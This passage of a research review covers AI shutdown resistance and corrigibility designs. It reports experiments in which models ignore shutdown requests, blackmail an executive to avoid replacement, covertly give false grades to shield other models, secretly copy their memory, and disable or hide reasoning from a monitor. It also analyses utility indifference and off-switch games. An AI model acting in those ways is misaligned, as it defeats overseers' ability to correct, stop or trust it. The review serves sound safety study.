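| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

*All figures are for Terminal-Bench 2.*

Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always stopped when its operator asked, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests. Fable 5 ignored almost all the planted requests, but it also ignored or refused nearly a quarter of the genuine ones when they had no signature. When a signature let it check who was asking, it complied with every genuine request. Doubt about the sender is a natural explanation for the failures without a signature, but in most of them the models just carried on with the task, so this explanation is partly a guess.

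Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off in *The Pushback Paradox*, between whether people can stop a model and whether they can exploit it. To test whether the model can be exploited, a user tells it to act and accept a lower payoff. To test whether it can be stopped, the user tells it to wait and give up a higher payoff. Seven of the twelve models mostly obeyed both instructions. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 would stop without also being exploitable.

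Biyani and colleagues had another model sort the reasons that models gave for carrying on. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason was that the request looked suspicious, at 39 per cent of failures. In each collection, the models justified between 12 and 26 per cent of failures by saying that the task took priority, and justified others by saying that the work was nearly done. After a warning that it had used most of its computing budget and must stop, Kimi K3 wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of failures came after the model had verified from its signature that the request was genuine. But in nearly a fifth of the SWE-chat failures, the model agreed to stop and then chose the "postpone" response, which looks more like a clumsy attempt to comply than a refusal.

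These tests begin when the shutdown request arrives, so they cannot detect an agent preventing the shutdown button from being pressed, which is the behaviour that Thornley's first theorem predicts. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to request shutdown would get a perfect score. The tests also measure only whether the model is willing to stop. Perez points out that a model produces requests for action and an ordinary program carries them out, so whoever controls that program can halt the system by revoking its access, whatever the model replies. A model's willingness matters more when nobody is watching closely enough to revoke access, or when the model can reach the controls.

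### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) tested sixteen models, each in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that day and that he was having an affair. Its instructions were to promote American interests, a goal its replacement would not share. The researchers wrote the scenario so that blackmail seemed the only way to prevent the replacement.

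Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick in none. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed him. An instruction not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced Opus 4's rate to 37 per cent. This effect was much weaker than that of the instruction to comply on o3 and GPT-5 in the maths test.

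No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has behaved this way in the same test, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026). In a longer account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the earlier behaviour to a gap in training. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training used conversations in which the model had no tools. They think that when a scenario allowed the model to act, it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story might do. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, together with stories about well-behaved AI systems, cut one experimental model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

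A zero score means less if the developer has trained the model on similar scenarios. Anthropic did this with Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 but not with other released models. Kutasov and colleagues found that such training could lower the rate of misbehaviour on the test without improving behaviour on a broader assessment, which makes the underlying problem harder to detect. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5. The later models' zero scores are therefore better evidence of a real change.

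### Models that protect other models

Models also sometimes interfere with the shutdown of other models. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz, led by the computer scientist Dawn Song. The researchers asked seven models to assess another model's work or manage its files when doing the job properly would lead to that model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected the other model, for example by giving it better marks than it deserved. They did so more for models they had worked well with, but also for some that had been uncooperative. Most acted covertly, but Claude Haiku 4.5 refused openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

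This is hard to explain as too much devotion to the assigned task, because the models failed at the task to protect the other model. Kahn contrasts the result with Google DeepMind research from March 2026, which found that earlier cases of blackmail and sabotage depended largely on prompts that stressed the importance of achieving a goal, and almost disappeared without such language. Song says her team's prompts did not contain it. Her team does not know what causes the behaviour, but its suggestions include role-playing, imitation of the training data and an idea of harm that safety training has made too broad.

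*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that models may also shield one another from retraining. The researchers showed models cases in which another model had refused its operator's instructions on ethical grounds, and asked them to label whether it had followed those instructions. Several Claude models usually gave a false label when the prompt warned that an accurate one would help train such refusals away, but did so far less often when an accurate label would protect the refusals. Giving the models a way to decline reduced the false labels but did not eliminate them. The researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models tend to approve of, so the results do not show that other developers' models are more honest.

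Developers increasingly use models to grade and monitor other models. A grader that assesses a failing model too favourably can block a correction that the model would have accepted.

### Whether models act differently in a test

Before the blackmail scenario, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in an evaluation or in real use. The model called the situation real in about a fifth of 500 runs. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of those runs, compared with 6.5 per cent of the runs it called an evaluation. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this comparison alone cannot show that recognising a test caused the difference.

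Lynch and colleagues cite more direct evidence from an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from zero to about 7 per cent when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test. Reading what a model writes is not enough to rule out such awareness. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant awareness of being evaluated but did not always state it.

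Models can also resist shutdown more when their reasoning treats the situation as a possible test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the maths experiment often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. If it was, getting round the notice might be the right answer.

Tests based on real work may be harder for models to recognise as tests. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.95 for SWE-bench, but 0.79 for SWE-chat, about the same as for transcripts of genuine use. If models resisted shutdown much less when they recognised a test, one might expect more non-compliance on SWE-chat, but its rate fell between those of the other two. The comparison is rough because the collections use different interfaces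 and scoring rules, and the models under test may detect signs of an evaluation that the judging models miss.

### An employee with the wrong instruction, or a leader clinging to office

A model that keeps solving maths problems after a shutdown notice could resemble an employee who follows the wrong one of two conflicting orders, or a leader who refuses to leave office. A single run looks the same in either case, so researchers have to change the situation and see whether the resistance goes away.

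Clearer orders should be enough to make the employee comply, and in the maths test they were enough for most models. Being allowed to finish the job first should also be enough. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda asked for shutdown only after the models had completed the task, all three complied every time. They also complied when the instructions said that shutdown would mean wiping them and installing a newer model. Thorstad reads the second result as a sign that models comply when they know the reason for a request. But those instructions also raised the stakes for any model that valued its own survival, so the models' compliance is evidence against that motive.

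One version of the blackmail scenario helps to separate the motives further. Anthropic gave the models no goal and described a replacement with exactly the same priorities. An agent that resisted replacement only to get its work done would have little reason to resist here. Consistent with this, GPT-4.1's blackmail rate fell from 80 per cent to zero and Claude Sonnet 3.7's from 65 per cent to 1, but Claude Opus 4's fell only from 96 to 86 per cent.

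Some of the models that still resorted to blackmail wrote that they doubted the successor really had the same priorities. Others argued that they had served the company well, so removing them must be a mistake, and a few wrote that self-preservation was critical. A chief executive facing dismissal might use the first two arguments sincerely or as an excuse, and Anthropic could not tell how much each motive contributed. It also found that models could seriously disobey without a wish to survive. When it guaranteed that the models would stay in operation but gave them a goal that conflicted with the company's, all sixteen leaked confidential documents at least some of the time.

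One of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues fits the leader better. Gemini had instructions to comply gracefully with a shutdown, and the operator asked it to wind up its work. Gemini secretly kept a copy of its memory and wrote that it would be "proactive about my own continuity". The researchers were looking for failures, so the case doesn't show how common this behavior is. The model may also have been acting out a familiar story about AI.

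Evidence from real use mostly suggests that models break rules to finish the tasks they are given, not to pursue goals of their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring caught the model working around safeguards in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions. In those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal that Anthropic could identify, though it sometimes overstated what the user had authorised. The earlier Mythos 5 also occasionally took reckless or destructive actions on users' behalf, and Anthropic's analysis of its internal workings indicated that it knew it was breaking the rules. Clearer instructions would help less with a model that knowingly breaks rules than with one that misunderstands them.

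Resistance that continued across unrelated tasks, with no assigned goal at stake and after a clear, verified shutdown order, would be strong evidence that a model was behaving like a leader clinging to office. Preparations to avoid shutdown before anyone had asked for it would be stronger evidence. Biyani and colleagues tested only goals that came from the prompt, and they note that goals acquired in training might produce more resistance. They suggest running their test on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have bad goals, which would help show whether the test can detect such models.

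## Designs and contracts that make an agent accept removal

The agent in the button example interferes because it values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. Its developers could make shutdown worth 10 as well. Leaving the button alone is then worth 10 whether or not anybody presses it. Interfering is worth 9, because the agent gives up 1 and gains nothing. This design, called *utility indifference*, compensates an agent so that it expects the same value whether or not it is shut down.

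Too much compensation creates the opposite problem. Suppose shutdown is worth 12, and the agent can raise the chance of a press from 0.3 to 0.95, again by giving up 1 unit of utility. Leaving the button alone is worth 10.6 and provoking a press is worth 10.9, so the agent tries to get itself shut down. Soares and colleagues prove in general that an agent will give up utility to prevent a press if the compensation is low enough, and to cause one if it is high enough.

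The safe range between the two depends on how much the agent loses by tampering. In the example, any compensation between 6 and about 11.5 keeps the agent away from the button. If the agent lost only 0.1 by tampering, the range would shrink to between 9.6 and about 10.15. Developers would therefore have to set the compensation almost exactly right for a capable agent, which can tamper with little loss.

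No fixed sum stays right for long, since an agent that has a stroke of luck suddenly has more to lose. Soares and colleagues therefore adapt a technique of Armstrong's that recalculates the compensation after each action. They give the agent a normal goal and a separate shutdown goal, which rewards it for stopping cleanly, and set:

compensation = (expected value of the normal goal if nobody presses the button) − (expected value of the shutdown goal if somebody does)

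Suppose the agent expects a value of 10 from its normal goal and 3 from its shutdown goal. Compensation of 7 brings the value of a shutdown up to 10. If the value it expects from its normal goal rises to 50, the compensation rises to 47. Once someone presses the button, the agent can no longer change the compensation, so it can do better only by shutting down well. Before the press, it will not give up any expected value to make a press more or less likely.

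### Two faults in the construction

An agent that is indifferent to shutdown has no reason to keep the shutdown button working. Suppose it is writing software to control construction machinery. One version halts the machines when somebody presses the button. The other ignores the button and saves a little effort, worth 0.01. If a shutdown came, the safe version would be worth 3 under the shutdown goal and the careless one perhaps −100. But the agent's compensation would rise from 7 to 110.01 to cover the difference. The agent expects 10 from the safe version and 10.01 from the careless one, so it writes the careless one. Soares and colleagues think this fault is hard to repair because it comes from balancing the payoffs. Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the fault but still leads agents to act as if they had false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

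The second fault is that the agent behaves as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, until somebody does. Soares and colleagues illustrate this with a coin toss that gives the agent 10 for heads and nothing for tails. If the agent only watches the toss, it can expect 5. It can expect 10 if it builds a mechanical arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands on tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, when the agent gets 10, and the compensation gives it 10 after tails too. For the same reason, the agent would want to dismantle anything that might press the button after good news, or to change the minds of programmers who planned to press it then. Soares and colleagues suggest that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix this.

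Getting such a goal into a trained system is also a practical problem. Thornley (2025) notes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that Armstrong specified a utility function but no method for instilling it. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) reviewed about ten proposals for agents that accept shutdown and found experimental support for only three, which did not include utility indifference.

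### Severance pay

Severance pay is the closest human counterpart to utility indifference. A *golden parachute* is a contract that pays executives who lose their jobs after a takeover, so that they have less reason to fight a bid that would benefit shareholders. The economists Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Charles Wang found that American companies with golden parachutes were more likely to receive takeover offers and to be acquired. The contracts may not explain all of the extra takeovers, because companies that expect a bid may be more willing to offer them. The economists also found that the shares of companies that adopted golden parachutes did worse than expected, around the time of adoption and afterwards. This may be because executives with less to fear from a takeover run the company less carefully or agree to bad deals.

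An executive's severance comes out of the company's money, so a payment that makes her more willing to leave can make the board less willing to dismiss her. Under utility indifference, the agent's compensation is a number in its own calculations, and its overseer spends nothing to provide it. A severance contract also fixes the sum years in advance, when nobody knows what the job will be worth to the executive, and it can replace only what money buys. Utility indifference compensates an agent in terms of whatever it values, so in principle it would work even on the executive who wants to see her railway finished.

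The first fault of utility indifference has a parallel in severance pay. An executive who would lose nothing if dismissed has no reason to obstruct the board, but she also has no reason to train a successor or keep usable records for one.

### Learning that leaves interruptions out

In 2016 Laurent Orseau and Armstrong examined how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning. Suppose a warehouse robot receives a reward of 6 for each indoor job and 10 for each outdoor job, but its operator interrupts half of the outdoor jobs, and the robot receives nothing for those. Outdoor jobs then earn it 5 on average. A robot that learns from this average will stay indoors, so its operator will have taught it to avoid being interrupted.

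Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. SARSA, a standard method, estimates the value of a step from what the agent did next, including anything the operator forced it to do. The robot therefore values going outdoors at 5. Q-learning, another standard method, uses the best action available at the next step, even if the robot did not get to take it. With Q-learning, the robot values going outdoors at 10, the same as it would without interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong called such agents *safely interruptible* and showed how to modify SARSA so that its agents are too.

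This is one of the three proposals with experimental support, and developers can apply it to ordinary learning algorithms. But its guarantee holds only if the situations the agent reasons about include neither the agent itself nor the shutdown signal, as Hudson (2026) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation*. An agent that understands what the button does could still plan around it.

A firm does something similar when it sends an employee home on certain days and leaves those days out of her appraisal, so she has no reason to turn down assignments that might be cut short. But unlike the robot in the example, which has no model of its operator, she knows the firm sent her home and can decide how to respond.

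### Agents that compare only histories of equal length

Thornley argued earlier that useful agents will usually care when they are shut down. That argument assumed complete preferences, so he drops this assumption in his own proposal. His agent has preferences between many pairs of histories in which it runs for the same length of time, but none between histories of different lengths. He counts an agent as preferring one option to another if it always chooses that option, and as lacking a preference if it chooses between them at random.

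People have gaps like this in their preferences. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always take mint with chips over plain mint. Adding chips improves the mint but doesn't break its tie with pistachio. For Thornley's agent, no improvement is large enough to break a tie between histories of different lengths.

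Thornley argues that such an agent would not choose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it. He reasons that a competent agent never treats any shutdown time as impossible, so resisting and allowing have the same possible shutdown times, with different odds. He also expects that a competent agent that lacks a preference among outcomes will not give anything up to shift the odds between them. For example, if a spinning wheel decides which ice cream you get and you have no preference among the flavours, you will not bribe the seller to bias the wheel.

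Thornley's example is a badly trained agent that cares only about making paperclips. Resisting shutdown means giving up one paperclip now, but it makes a late shutdown much more likely.

| Choice | Paperclips if shut down early | Paperclips if shut down late | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

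An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. Thornley's agent compares its choices separately for each length of time it might run before shutdown. In both cases, allowing shutdown gives it one more paperclip than resisting, so it allows shutdown even though its goal is wrong.

Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent will act as if it could not affect when it is shut down. It can still plan ahead, and will pass up a dollar today for three tomorrow even though an early shutdown would leave it with nothing. The distortion is milder than under utility indifference, because the agent can allow for the risk of shutdown instead of ignoring it. But a version of the coin-toss fault remains, because the agent may gain by arranging in advance for something to resist shutdown if the news is good. Thornley expects this to be rare, since the agent would need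 a way to bind itself, and doing so would use resources.

The closest human equivalent to Thornley's design is a fixed term of office. An official who cannot extend her term has no reason to try, and can concentrate on what she achieves within it. But she may still want to stay, and look for a way to change the rules. Thornley's agent would not change them even if it could, unless doing so required no sacrifice. He accepts that an agent might block its shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the button because that was the most convenient site, so he suggests giving people several ways to shut it down.

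### What indifference to length costs

An agent that ignores its effect on its own shutdown can be reckless. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and it earns a further $100 if it is still running afterwards. It has a 99 per cent chance of still running if it works honestly, and a 1 per cent chance if it steals. Honest work therefore earns the user about $100 on average, and theft $3. The agent still steals, because theft brings in $1 more whether or not the agent is shut down.

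Thorstad compares this reasoning to arguing that you shouldn't pay taxes because, whether or not you are jailed, you would rather have kept the money. But paying makes jail less likely. Thornley replies to objections of this kind that the argument fails for taxpayers because they would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, whereas his agent has no such preference between a long history and a short one. This defends the agent's consistency, but its user does have that preference, and the user loses $97.

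Thorstad calls such losses a safety tax and argues that they have no upper limit. He imagines a grid in which an agent can collect a nearby coin in two steps, or press a button that gives it three more steps and collect a second coin as well. An agent with no preference between shorter and longer runs presses the button only half the time, however much the second coin is worth. Hudson objects that the agent gives full weight to the possibility of surviving a shutdown command, even when that is very unlikely. Developers can choose in advance how much weight each run length gets, but the agent will not revise those weights when its own actions change how likely each length is.

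Thornley answers that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it, for example to care about obeying the law. This is a good answer for small thefts, but a much weaker one if the reckless act does damage that retraining cannot undo.

### Training agents to be indifferent to length

Cullen and colleagues, who include Thornley, have trained agents of this kind. They run an agent through the same small grid 32 times without letting it remember its earlier runs, and reduce its reward for choosing a length that it has already chosen often. In a simplified form, the reward for collecting coins is:

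reward = λ^(a − n/k) × (coins collected ÷ most coins available at that length)

Here λ is a number below 1, *a* is the number of earlier runs with the same length as the current one, *n* is the total number of earlier runs and *k* is the number of lengths available. Suppose λ is 0.9 and the agent has made three long runs and one short one. Another long run would multiply its reward by 0.9, and a short one would multiply it by about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best strategy is to choose a length at random and then collect as many coins as that length allows.

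On grids they had not seen, the agents scored about 0.75 for randomness, where 1 is an even split between two run lengths, compared with 0 for conventionally trained agents. They were also 11 to 18 per cent better at collecting the coins available at the length they had chosen. Cullen and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that choosing at random kept the agents from learning their training grids too closely. The coin-collection score does not capture Thorstad's safety tax, because an agent that takes a short run and collects the one coin within reach gets the maximum score.

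They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the grids. In 1,000 new cases, it chose the long run 436 times and the short run 564 times, and always took the best coin available for the length it chose. A conventionally trained model chose the long run every time.

The test closest to real shutdown gave a weaker result. In 100 prompts, the models could influence a human overseer in order to keep running. The conventionally trained model did so 91 per cent of the time and the other model 47 per cent. By Thornley's theory the second figure should be zero, because the option that kept human oversight also gave the higher reward at each length. A rate near one half looks like the random choice that Thornley said competent agents would avoid. The model may have learned to pick at random between lengths without learning to avoid giving up reward to change the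 odds of each length. Cullen and colleagues plan to test directly whether learning the first behaviour leads to the second.

### Rewarding the agent as if it had refused

Hudson tries to avoid the safety tax entirely. His *corrigibility transformation* turns almost any goal into a version that accepts correction. It first gives the agent an effective way to refuse shutdown without penalty, so the agent has no reason to put effort into other methods, such as disabling the button or deceiving its operator. Next, it rewards each action by its predicted value assuming the agent will refuse, whether or not it does. Finally, it adds a small bonus for accepting.

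Using the figures from the button example, suppose the agent can now disable the button completely, losing 1 if it does, and the bonus for accepting is 0.1.

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight to the task, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight to the task, accept shutdown | 7 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
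| Disable the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent now does best by going straight to its task and accepting shutdown if it comes. For this to work, it must care only about the reward for its current action, which it receives after choosing the action but before carrying it out. If it cared about future rewards, it would again have a reason to avoid shutdown. Hudson proves that the transformed goal does not reduce performance until somebody requests a correction. The proof assumes that the rest of the world responds to an agent's actions and not to its goals. Interfering with corrections must also leave the agent at least slightly worse off, or it would have no reason not to interfere.

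A company could imitate this by paying a manager for each decision as soon as she made it, based on what the decision would be worth if she stayed to see it through. If the board then removed her, she would keep what she had already earned. But she would still care about next year's pay, and she would have a reason to exaggerate her forecasts. The transformation depends on an agent that does not care about future rewards. To deal with exaggerated forecasts, Hudson suggests making two predictors compete, so that neither gains by steering the agent towards actions that are easy to predict.

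In a grid based on the button example, agents trained on the transformed goal usually behaved as intended. Agents almost never did so when they had ordinary rewards, extra rewards for accepting corrections, or acceptance built in. The transformed goal had a smaller advantage in a second grid, where a large reward for accepting corrections worked about as well.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. A monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time. When Hudson described the transformed goal in the prompt, the rate fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. The models still tried to cheat in about nine cases out of ten, but they did it openly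 and let the monitor stop them. This is the intended result, since the design changes only how an agent treats correction. But Hudson put the goal in a prompt rather than training the models on it, so the result shows only that they can follow such a goal when told to, much as o3 and GPT-5 did when told to comply with shutdown.

### Ranked duties

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, argues that developers should stop trying to fit correction and usefulness into a single reward. He considers environments where an agent earns nothing after it shuts down, where a tampering action permanently replaces its reward with one more than twice as high as any it could otherwise get, and where some outcomes that people consider catastrophic still earn a positive reward. He proves that no single reward function, added up over time, can satisfy all the conditions for corrigibility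 in every such environment. His proof covers agents that give future rewards some weight, so it does not contradict Hudson's result, which covers agents that give them none.

Nayebi's alternative is to give the agent five separate objectives in order of priority:

1. Wait for human approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large or irreversible side effects.
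5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its weighted scores on all five objectives, and the weights differ so much that success at the task can never make up for failing to defer. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10 and the weights are 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1. The agent scores 1 on the first objective for waiting and −1 for acting without approval, so waiting earns it 86 more points on that objective. Waiting also leaves the off switch intact. On the other three objectives, the most the agent could gain by acting without approval is 44 for truthfulness, 21 for side effects and 20 for the task, which comes to 85, so it waits.

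Nayebi proves that such an agent defers, keeps the switch working and tells the truth, in a version of the *off-switch game*, where an AI system chooses between acting, switching itself off and letting a human decide. He extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps. If the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly, the chance of a violation is at most proportional to the size of the errors, and wider gaps between the weights reduce it. These results are theoretical, and Nayebi describes the remaining work as the ordinary machine-learning problem of teaching a system each objective accurately. Thornley expects this step to cause the trouble. A system that has learned a slightly wrong idea of truthfulness will give that wrong idea the same high priority.

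An agent that waits for approval before every action can work only as fast as people can judge its proposals. Nayebi also shows that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so an agent can defer perfectly and still do more harm than good. To rule this out, he has to assume a vigilant overseer, as Carey and Everitt did. If an attacker modifies the agent, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever break the rules, although people can check its behaviour over a limited period.

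Professions rank duties in much the same way. In many countries a lawyer's duty to the court overrides her duty to the client, so she may not lie to a judge, however much the client stands to gain. But a lawyer under pressure can persuade herself that a misleading statement isn't really a lie. Similarly, an agent whose weights prevent it from trading truth for success can still misjudge what counts as true.

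### Correction as the only goal

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal. The agent would do useful work because its principal asked it to, and would have no aims of its own that correction could interfere with. He hopes that even a roughly corrigible agent would help its developers find and fix its remaining flaws.

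A cruder version makes shutdown the goal. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes a design in which shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. The agent shuts down at the first opportunity, which is fairly safe but not very useful. Other researchers have suggested making such an agent earn its shutdown by working. Harms's agent would not need this arrangement, because it would want people to be able to shut it down without wanting to be shut down.

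It is hard to say exactly what such an agent should want. Thornley observes that avoiding shutdown by manipulating the user counts as resistance but avoiding it by doing good work does not, and that telling the two apart requires knowing a good deal about what people want. He raises this as a problem for training agents to dislike resisting shutdown. It is more serious for Harms, whose agent has no other goal to fall back on if it learns the distinction badly. By contrast, Cullen and colleagues can check whether an agent chooses at random between lengths by counting its choices.

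Harms's proposal resembles an oath of office, in which an official swears to put a constitution or a sovereign above her own interests. But the official still has those interests and may break the oath for their sake. An agent whose only goal was to keep the oath would have nothing to gain by breaking it. It would also have no values of its own that might lead it to refuse a bad order, so its safety would depend entirely on the people entitled to give orders.

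## Overseers who lack the information to act

An agent with no values of its own would depend on its overseers to notice when something was going wrong. But overseers usually know less about the work than the agent doing it. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a board, but the board may defer to the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

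In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal hires an agent to look into several projects that seem alike at first. If the principal learns what the projects are worth, she picks her own favourite. If only the agent learns, he proposes his favourite and she approves it. If neither learns anything, they do nothing, because some of the projects would be disastrous. The principal can always overrule the agent, but it makes sense not to when she is uninformed, because his favourite is worth something to her on average and a blind choice could be much worse.

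Before subtracting the cost of finding out, the principal expects:

profit = P × B + (1 − P) × A × α × B

Here P and A are the chances that the principal and the agent become informed, B is the principal's profit from her favourite project, and α is the fraction of that profit she can expect from the agent's favourite. Suppose B is 100, α is 0.6, P is 0.2 and A is 0.8. Her expected profit is 58.4, and the agent's proposal prevails 64 per cent of the time. If extra work leaves her less time to investigate and P falls to 0.05, she keeps the same formal authority, but the agent's proposal prevails 76 per cent of the time and her expected profit falls to 50.6.

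Urgency has a similar effect. Directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. The principal could investigate more, but that has a cost beyond her time. An agent who expects her to overrule him has less reason to look for good projects, and if their aims differ enough he may also tell her less. (OpenAI's board gave a lack of candour as its reason for dismissing Altman.)

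This mechanism carries over easily to AI because it doesn't require an agent that wants power. The agent only has to know more than an overseer who would find it hard to catch up. A programmer who accepts an AI system's changes because checking them would take all afternoon has given the system real authority over the code. The principal-agent model also assumes that the principal knows roughly how well the agent's interests match hers and can count on his favourite project leaving her better off, which may not be true with AI. If his favourite project instead lost her 50, approving his proposals as before would turn her expected gain of 58.4 into a loss of 12.

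### The off-switch game

Aghion and Tirole explain when a principal leaves a decision to her agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead examines when an agent will leave a decision to its principal. In the game, which Nayebi adapted for his proof, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking, switch itself off or wait for the human to decide.

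Suppose the robot thinks the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who never errs | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |
| Wait for a human who errs with probability *e* | 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e |

A perfect human blocks the robot's act only when it would harm her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the act would be good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to protect its off switch, because the human's decision gives it information about the act. An agent under utility indifference has no reason to protect its switch, and neither would this robot if the switch went off at random,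 as it might in a lightning storm.

A human who makes mistakes is less useful to the robot. With these numbers, the robot waits only if the human's error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. If it is 90 per cent sure that the act is good, acting at once is worth 8 and waiting is worth 9 − 10*e*, so the limit falls to 0.1. When the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that leans towards acting will defer only to someone who errs less often than it expects to err itself. This can be sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off. But the robot relies on its own estimate of its reliability, so an overconfident robot will also stop deferring to people who know better.

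*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any belief about the act and any pattern of human error. The pattern of errors matters as well as their rate. An overseer who approves everything, like Aghion and Tirole's principal when she is uninformed, errs only when the act is harmful. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. The robot has no reason to disable its off switch, but the switch makes no difference to what happens.

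Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a human whose mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. That is plausible for slips of attention but less so for mistakes that come from ignorance, since higher stakes don't make a decision easier to understand.

### Wrong goals and private information

The off-switch game assumes that the robot, though it may be unsure what the human wants, is right about the range of possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) drops this assumption. In its example, an AI system chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and the human knows which value is correct. The programmers also have a one-in-ten chance of having made a sign error, in which case the system believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54.

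The faulty system can learn from the human's orders which case it is in, but it prefers the risky action in both. It can therefore learn exactly what she knows and still ignore her. Ignoring her does harm in 5 per cent of cases, lowering the expected value by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so the human loses on average whatever she orders.

Carey then makes the system obey shutdown commands whatever it believes about their value. The human can now expect 0.9, provided the system can't avoid the point where she can press the button. The faulty version avoids that point if it can. Carey's example shows that such failures are possible, but it doesn't show that they are common, and a sign error is an unusually simple fault. But people want a shutdown button partly in case the designers have made a mistake, and the theorem assumes they haven't made this kind of mistake. Carey would prefer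 a system whose obedience depended on something easier to check, such as one small verified component.

The philosopher Sven Neth raised two other doubts about the theorem in 2025. The theorem works like a standard result in decision theory, which says that if an agent maximises expected value, free information never makes it worse off on average. Neth argued that an AI agent might not value learning in this way. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for instance, may sometimes prefer not to find out. He also argued that even an agent that did value learning might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

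A rational human and a system that shares her goals can still run into trouble if each knows something the other doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI system has code that may delete a user's unwanted files. Only the user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and only the AI knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

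| User's system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks permission, a user with the old system should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 to her on average. A user with the new system should agree, because it is worth 2 on average. The overall expected value is 1, but it rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. The AI bypasses the user, even though she is perfectly rational, because she would sometimes refuse good code that she could not distinguish from code that would crash her computer. An official may likewise act without asking her minister if she expects him to refuse a sound proposal that he cannot understand.

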